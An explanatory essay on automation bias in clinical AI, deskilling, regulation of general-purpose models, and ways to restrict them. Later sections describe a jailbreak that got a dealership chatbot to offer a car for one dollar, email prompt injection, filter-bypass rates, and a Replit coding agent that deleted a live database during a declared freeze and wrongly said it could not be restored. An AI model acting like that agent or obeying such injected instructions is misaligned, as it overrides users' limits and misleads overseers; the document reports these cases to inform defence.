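Radiologists and the program miss some of the same cancers, partly because some cancers are faint and hard for anyone to see. The program's output can also cause shared misses by changing where the radiologist looks or what the radiologist believes. This influence is called automation bias. Researchers measure it by giving people wrong output and counting errors of commission (following the output) and errors of omission (missing what the program did not flag).

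### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

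In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion and with a wrong one | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear, without the AI mark and with it |
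|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the second, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings. The tasks also differ. A reader can see that a marked blood vessel is normal, but the line between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a reader may have less reason to hold to their own assessment when the system disagrees.

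The mammography figures somewhat exaggerate the harm because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap is the help that a right suggestion gave. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that a bare category can sway even experienced specialists, but it can't show how often this will happen in a hospital.

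People don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from AI rather than a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting the program raised more false alarms than a human did.

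### Missing what the machine missed

The person reading the image can disagree with a wrong suggestion from the program, but when the program fails to mark a cancer, that person has no suggestion to question.

*Automation bias in action* tested 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 exams without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI program. The program had missed a cancer in 14 of the exams. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without the program and 39% with it.

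Applied to the earlier example, these results mean a reader working alone would miss 29% of the cancers that the program misses, while a reader who had seen the program's output would miss 61%. If the program misses 10% of all cancers, the share that both the program and the reader miss rises from 2.9% to 6.1%. These figures are rough because they come from only 14 such cancers and 10 readers.

AI support can still improve the average result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a test on 150 mammography exams, radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI than without it. The Swedish screening trial also showed that radiologists and a program can work well together. These findings are compatible with the British one, because a program that finds many extra cancers can make up for a few that its users miss with it but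 would have found alone.

### Why people stop catching errors

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the hardest part of the job. Designers automate whatever they know how to. The operator must watch the machine and take over when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but the operator now gets less practice.

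Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had this kind of job. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators have the least experience of failure.

A good record makes the problem worse because it makes trusting the program reasonable. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly 98% of the time, a doctor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The program is right and the doctor wrong in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases. The doctor is right and the program wrong in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. When they disagree, the program is therefore right about 84% of the time. A doctor with no other information should defer to the program, but a doctor who always defers never corrects its errors.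 The doctor's review is useful only if the doctor can tell in which disagreements the program is wrong, and the outside facts that Relins and Birks emphasise matter most for making that judgment.

Rare failures are also harder to see. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe makes the same point about screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposing that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. If a program misses 10% of those cancers, about one exam in 2,500 will contain a cancer it missed. In the British experiment, nearly one exam in four did. Real readers therefore get much less practice at catching the program's misses than the readers in the experiment did, though they also have more reason to be careful, because a patient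 is involved.

Workload also makes errors harder to catch. Hospitals often buy a program to save reading time, and the easiest way to save it is to spend less time on exams the program hasn't marked. Too many false alarms lead to the opposite mistake, dismissing alerts that are correct. Most alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model were false, so a busy nurse who dismissed them all would usually have been right but would also have dismissed the true ones.

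### Whether unaided skill fades

Bainbridge's point about practice raises the question of whether doctors who use AI become worse at working without it. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, where a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a program that marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

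Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced such a program with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

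The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The Hospitalist also reports that detection fell further in centres that started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre that had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

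Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
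| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the program was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided rate fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the program, since it didn't help them even while they were using it. The result also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group would allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Together, the two studies make a lasting, severe loss of skill look unlikely over a few months, but they provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from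 the start and never learn to work without it.

### Scores compared with fluent text

Relins and Birks expect people to defer more to fluent prose than to a score. Sánchez thinks this is plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Doctors do follow faulty advice from language models. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If all of the harm came from the three cases with faulty advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each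 group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

Doctors can also underuse a language model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have been unable to tell when to accept the model's advice, because checking a written diagnosis means repeating most of the reasoning, whereas a marked spot on an image is quick to check. Sánchez treats this explanation as an untested hypothesis. It is close to what Relins and Birks would predict.

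*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to a direct comparison. Each of 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system, such as "pneumonia". The advice was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the advice for a quarter of the images, and for the rest they also saw a written explanation, a heat map showing which areas had influenced the system, or both.

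When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Written explanations were most misleading when they described the image largely accurately but accompanied a wrong diagnosis. In those cases, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation. Participants liked the written explanations best and thought the system with heat maps was less accurate, although the same classifier produced all the advice.

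But the overall effect was small. Participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when it came with text and 63.8% when it didn't. When the system was right but its explanation was poor, the text made them more accurate, because they went along with the advice anyway. The experiment compared a label alone with a label plus text, so it doesn't show what would happen if a full written assessment replaced the label.

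We can't settle the matter by comparing results across experiments either. The largest drop in accuracy reported here came from a bare BI-RADS category, but the radiologists in that experiment had been led to trust it and had little other information. The evidence suggests that fluent text makes over-reliance somewhat worse, but it doesn't support the idea that a score is safe because it is short.

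### What the remedies achieve

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* sorts the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is.

One simple way to try to help people catch an AI system's errors is to have them answer before they see its output. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

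People who answer a question before seeing a system's answer can still be persuaded to change their minds afterwards. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answer with passages from medical texts that it cited as evidence. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

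In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Still, hospitals often treat citations as a safeguard because they encourage checking, and here physicians seem to have relied on citations that looked relevant instead of checking the model's answer.

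A stricter version keeps the two opinions separate until both are final. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists as an independent reader. One radiologist and the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.02), with half as many human readings, but 38% more exams went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. This arrangement prevents the program from influencing the first human reading, though the radiologists who arbitrate may still defer to it.

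Showing the machine's uncertainty belongs to the second group. Kim and colleagues (2024) had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate. This works only if the machine reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, and a network relying on a shortcut may not. If it missed a cancer, a low suspicion score would further reassure the person reading the image.

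Training does not reliably protect people from an AI system's errors. All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the faulty advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Inserting test cases deals most directly with the rarity of failures. Airport security staff already see fictional weapons among the real bags. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people also missed fewer rare targets when told they were making more errors than they really were, but a hospital would struggle to keep up that deception with its radiologists for long.

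A hospital could instead reuse old exams in which the program missed a cancer that doctors later found. If it added one such exam to every 250 new ones, radiologists would read 0.4% more exams, and cancers the program hadn't marked would be about 11 times as common as in the earlier example. A radiologist who reads 5,000 new exams a year would see about 20 planted cancers and 2 real ones that the program had missed. Twenty results are too few to judge one radiologist fairly, but a department of ten would collect 200 a year, enough to tell whether its radiologists overlook 30% or 60% of the cancers the program misses.

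## General models used as narrow tools

A radiologist who checks Transpara, the mammography program, knows what kind of mistake to expect, because its only possible errors are a wrong mark or a wrong score. Many newer single-task products are less predictable because they run on a general-purpose model.

### Proteins and laundry

Until recently, specialised programs were so much better at many technical jobs that few people would have used a general-purpose model instead. The gap has narrowed in protein design, a field closely related to AlphaFold's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

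In one laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

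General-purpose models have also begun to control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano and to add numbers on an abacus. The models did much worse at household chores. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

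Dedicated robot-control systems no longer have a clear lead over language models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the company Playground, reports that in November 2026 language models took the top two places on the company's index of robot-control benchmarks.

Suppose a company used GPT-6.2 in a robot that only stocks shelves. The model steering the robot could also design proteins. The argument that a narrow system lacks the abilities needed to escape human control or help someone make a weapon therefore wouldn't apply to this robot. The robot may still be safe, but for a reason other than a lack of ability.

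### What a new use costs

As Relins and Birks argue, a narrow tool is expensive to build, while a new use of a general-purpose model may need only a prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force could build a narrow tool for £300,000 and run it for 0.1p a case, or set up a product based on a general-purpose model for £2,000 and run it for 5p a case. The narrow tool would become cheaper only after about 6.1 million cases, which would take a force with 10,000 cases a year about 600 years. If the force also spent £100,000 on testing the general-purpose product, it would still take about 400 years. Skipped safety work therefore accounts for only part of the general-purpose model's price advantage, and a rule that required testing would not necessarily make buyers return to narrow tools.

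When each use of a general model is expensive, building a narrow system can be cheaper. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared ways of controlling a real two-armed robot, which normally needs either special code or newly collected training data for each task. GPT-6 Astra chose and handled the right object in 90% of the harder tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. A factory that repeated the task 1,000 times a day would pay about $5,000 a day, and would soon save money by building a narrow controller.

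Public services have many tasks that are too small or too varied to justify a purpose-built tool. Relins and Birks cite a British government review which estimated that fully digitising public services could save more than £45 billion a year, with AI a central part of the plan. Staff have also adopted general models without waiting for their employers. Bright and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 British public service professionals, and 22% were already using generative AI at work.

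In medicine, the most common products of this kind are probably AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's notes. The Permanente Medical Group, a large American physicians' organisation, reported in 2025 that 7,260 of its doctors had used scribes in about 2.6 million appointments over 63 weeks. It estimated that the scribes saved 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds an appointment.

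### How the FDA approaches these devices

Products that interpret images or advise on treatment usually face closer regulation than scribes do. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program that was reportedly among the first of its kind derived from a foundation model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Its developers trained it on many chest X-rays, so it seems closer to Transpara than to a chatbot.

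Software that writes whole radiology reports is a larger step. In November, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given its report-drafting software, which also uses a foundation model, a "breakthrough" designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). The designation speeds up review, but the company still needs permission to sell the software.

The FDA has not settled how to review such products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which it stresses is neither guidance nor policy on the introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper would grade a product's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be.

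The agency is considering a testing approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside ordinary care without letting it affect any patient. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that this is largely the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. Lenz adds that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should decide what a product with such varied outputs must achieve to pass.

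The FDA acknowledges that the older method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical when the range of both is so large. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says it has been reluctant to make that trade for other devices. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so firm rules will probably take some time.

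### Judging the model or the product

The discussion paper is fairly definite that reviewers would evaluate the finished device for the use its maker intends, not the foundation model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Relins and Birks take nearly the opposite position. They say the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper", so a product built on a general-purpose model needs the assurance appropriate to general-purpose AI, however small its advertised task. They extend the rule to chains of programs. If a language model extracts a few facts from a witness statement and passes them to a simple risk calculator, the whole chain counts as general-purpose, because a mistake in the facts will carry through to the score.

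One objection is that a product's other abilities shouldn't count against it if it does its own task well in a good test, because that task is what the buyer cares about. A parcel company that runs a chatbot for delivery questions, for example, doesn't care whether the underlying model can also write sonnets.

Suppose a developer tests the chatbot on 3,000 ordinary conversations and it never strays from the subject of deliveries. If it strayed in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. In a million conversations a year, up to about 1,000 could still stray. The company might reasonably accept that, and it could decide this without studying the model's other abilities.

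But the result applies to ordinary customers and the version of the model the developer tested. A person who wants the chatbot to do something else will send it messages unlike any in the test. The supplier may also replace the model next month. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how device makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to such updates.

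The agency therefore suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model, which device makers could then cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Monitoring after sale might also have to cover the underlying model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*.

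Which side is right depends on the harm. For ordinary errors, testing the product seems sufficient if the output is small enough to check and the model doesn't change. Relins and Birks's rule looks stronger for misuse and loss of control, because the danger depends on what the model could do if the product's restrictions failed.

### Four ways to restrict a general model

The parcel company has four main ways to limit its chatbot to deliveries, all of which leave the model's other abilities in place. Developers can also try to remove those abilities from the model.

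| Restriction | In the parcel chatbot | What applies the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The model reads "discuss only deliveries" before each conversation | The model itself |
| Training to refuse | The developer trains the model on examples of politely declining other subjects | The model itself |
| Filters | A separate program blocks questions and replies that aren't about deliveries | Usually a second, smaller model |
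| Permissions | The software lets the chatbot look up a parcel by its tracking number, and nothing else | Ordinary code with fixed rules |

Instructions are the easiest restriction to apply and the weakest. The model receives both the instructions and the customer's messages as text, so it has to infer which text to obey. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested how well instructions keep a model to its task. They gave 20 openly available models a specific job in the prompt, then asked some questions that belonged to the job and others that didn't, including off-topic questions reworded to look relevant. To score well, a model had to answer the questions that belonged to the job and decline the others.

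The best model scored about 80%, the larger Qwen model about 78%, and the Llama 3 family about 24% on average. Reminding the models of their job alongside each question improved scores a great deal, by 41% for one Llama model. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but the results suggest that relying on a sentence in a prompt is risky.

A model can be trained to refuse requests outside its task. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,080 artificial conversations in which a user tries to pull a chatbot away from its assigned subject. Models trained on these conversations stayed on topic better than GPT-4 Turbo, a much more capable general model at the time. The method fails when a request looks unlike the training examples, and it can also make a model decline questions it should answer.

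A refusal is also poor evidence of what a model can do. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. On the questions they did answer, they scored higher than a newer model the group was evaluating. A model that refuses 90% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right scores only 6% overall, even though anyone who gets past the refusals will have a fairly knowledgeable assistant.

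Filters have an advantage over both of these methods, because a customer who talks the model into a reply it shouldn't give must also get that reply past a separate program. The best-known measurements concern dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract forbidden information. Filters on both inputs and outputs cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic.

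A 4.4% success rate is low for one attempt, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who tried fifty times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person learns from each failure and a company can ban the account. In a public trial of Anthropic's filters, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, and four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge.

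Testing a model without its filters shows how much depends on them. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled its biological risk filters so that the testers could examine the model without them. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than any other the group had tested before.

Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than those who try a fixed list of tricks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including prompting, training and filtering methods. Its attacks defeated most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that people can still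 consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

A much stricter filter than the others is possible when a product should only ever answer "high-risk" or "low-risk". Ordinary code can reject any other output, so no prompt can get an essay out of the product. The label may still be wrong, and someone who controlled the input could use the two labels to get yes-or-no answers to other questions, one at a time. But misusing a model this way is slow and easy to spot in the records. This kind of filter is the best argument for the packaging, and Relins and Birks's rule gives it too little weight.

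### Least privilege

Unlike the other three restrictions, permissions don't depend on what the model writes. If the parcel chatbot's software has no command for issuing refunds, the chatbot can't issue a refund even if it promises one to a customer.

This follows a rule that engineers call least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put this rule first among ten principles for managing AI agents. Under it, the parcel chatbot could read only one parcel's record at a time, after the customer had supplied the tracking number, and could not change the record.

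An assistant that reads email and sends files is harder to restrict, because it needs both permissions to be useful. Someone could email it hidden instructions to forward private documents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that divides the work to prevent this. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the emails but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against fixed rules, such as who may receive a document.

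This assistant completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with the protection in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. That seems a small loss in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. Tests of coding agents by Qu and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the same model overstepped far less often in the more cautious product.

The loss in performance can be larger. When Toropov let GPT-6 Astra choose only from a list of ready-made robot movements, the model succeeded in just 25% of the simpler tests. It was also working from written descriptions, so the short list may not explain the whole loss. Still, a loss like this could give a company in a hurry a reason to hand over more control than a task needs.

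Permissions fail mostly because they are too broad. They also can't separate good uses of an allowed action from bad ones. An agent allowed to email customers can send them false information, and the software will deliver it like any other email.

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, was using a chatbot built on ChatGPT to answer customers' questions on its website. Visitors found that it would also write computer code. One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed.

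The dealership didn't sell Bakke the car, and it removed the chatbot. The chatbot's instructions, whatever they were, had failed to keep it to its job. A filter on subject matter would probably have stopped the requests for code, but it would have been less useful against Bakke, because his request was about a car. To stop him, the dealership needed a rule that any price in a reply had to come from its own price list, which ordinary software could have checked.

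The dealership's chatbot already had tight permissions. It could not draw up a contract or register a sale, so the episode did little more than embarrass the dealership. A chatbot can do more harm than that just by giving a wrong answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because a chatbot on its website had misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. Tighter permissions would not have helped the airline, since the chatbot had only answered a question within its own subject.

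### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent ran on general-purpose language models but offered one service, writing and running software. After more than a week, Lemkin declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission.

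The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Some accounts mistakenly describe the incident as the loss of a company's code. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the records. He tried anyway and succeeded, so the lasting harm seems to have been mostly lost time and trust.

Lemkin had given the agent a clear instruction, which is the weakest of the four restrictions. Training the agent to refuse other subjects would not have helped, because managing a database is part of building an application. A filter might have caught the command if somebody had thought to list it as dangerous. A limit on permissions was plainly missing, because the agent had the same powers over the live database as over test data.

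Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a new feature could damage only a copy. It also promised a mode where users could plan changes with the agent without letting it edit the code.

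## Whether a capable system can be made narrow in fact

After its coding agent deleted a live database, Replit reduced what the agent could damage, but the models behind it kept all their abilities. The argument that a narrow system can't escape human control requires a system that lacks the abilities needed to escape, yet is still good enough at its job to be worth using. Developers can try to build a system that learns only what its job requires, or they can start with a general-purpose model and remove the rest.

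### Learning a hard task through easier ones

The obvious way to build a narrow system is to train it only on its own task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial puzzle to test whether this always works.

Each puzzle contains a row of 64 zeros and ones. In a simple task, four of the 64 positions matter, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions matter from examples with correct answers. There are four simple tasks, each with its own four positions, and a few extra digits indicate which task to do. When these digits indicate all four tasks at once, the network has to do a composite task, which is to determine whether the number of ones in all 16 positions is odd or even.

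The composite task is very hard to learn directly because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, since the last digit can flip the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

A network that has learned the simple tasks can find the composite answer much more easily, because it only has to combine four answers it can already work out. Suppose the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones. The simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, so the composite answer is even.

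Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks, so only a fifth of the examples came from the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone. Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

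These networks had two layers of neurons between input and output. Networks with one such layer learned from the mixture in 19 of 40 runs, but much more slowly. This fits the explanation above, because a second layer lets a network compute the simple answers first and then combine them.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such a strong effect. They note that a self-driving car doesn't need training on the vast range of text that a language model does. Partial knowledge also helps in most real tasks. For example, a network that recognises only some signs of breast cancer does better than guessing. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but it can't show how often this happens.

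### Cutting a general network down

If a skill does require broad training, developers could train a broad network and then keep only the part they want. One method is pruning, which deletes neurons or other components. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

In the parity networks, skills often shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with brief retraining. A little training could often bring back part of the second skill too. The amount of overlap depended on the network's random starting point, and in some networks the deletions removed the second skill.

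They got a better result by preparing the network before pruning it. They trained it further on the wanted task with a penalty on its weights, the adjustable numbers attached to each neuron. In symbols, training minimised

error on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

where Σ adds up the penalty over all neurons and λ sets its strength. Two weights of size 1 cost √2, or about 1.4, if they belong to the same neuron, and 2 if they belong to different neurons. The penalty therefore favours networks that use few neurons and leave the rest near zero. After this treatment, which engineers call regularisation, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

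Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. They first tested the three methods on classifying images of even handwritten digits. To reach 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed fewer neurons or less data than networks made by the other two methods. The researchers then tested language models on predicting the next piece of text in Python programs. Again, pruning a general model (Llama-3.2-1B) and retraining it briefly took less data than the other two methods to produce a network of the same size and quality.

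Deleting components of the language model at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of "Python neurons" that this method could find.

The researchers didn't test whether the pruned digit and language models had lost their other skills. A pruned model is smaller, but it may be nearly as general as before. Pruning also requires a general model to start with, so it doesn't help anyone who wants developers to stop building such models.

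### Training on one subject only

Some developers avoid the problem by training a model only on its task. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model that calculates how rotating shafts bend and wear out. It has 37.5 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a large general model, and it learned only from 60,000 worked problems that a conventional program generated.

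On 6,000 new problems of the same kind, Mini-Enedina's answers passed all the automatic checks of structure and numerical grounding, although it often failed to stop properly after the longest ones. When the researchers asked about history or literature, it didn't decline to answer, but it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. Its abilities, as well as its instructions, are clearly narrow.

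It is less clear that Mini-Enedina is strong. A conventional program had already solved every problem in its training data, so an engineer could run that program instead. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the model with a general one trained further on the same problems, and that no engineer assessed its answers.

They argue that a model of fixed size will do better in one field if it doesn't have to cover others, provided the fields are independent enough. That condition failed in the parity experiment, where the composite task depended on the simple ones, and leaving those out made the network worse at the one task its developers wanted.

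### Leaving out the dangerous parts

A less drastic approach is to train a general model on nearly everything and leave out one dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. For a gentler version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

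The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they evaluated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

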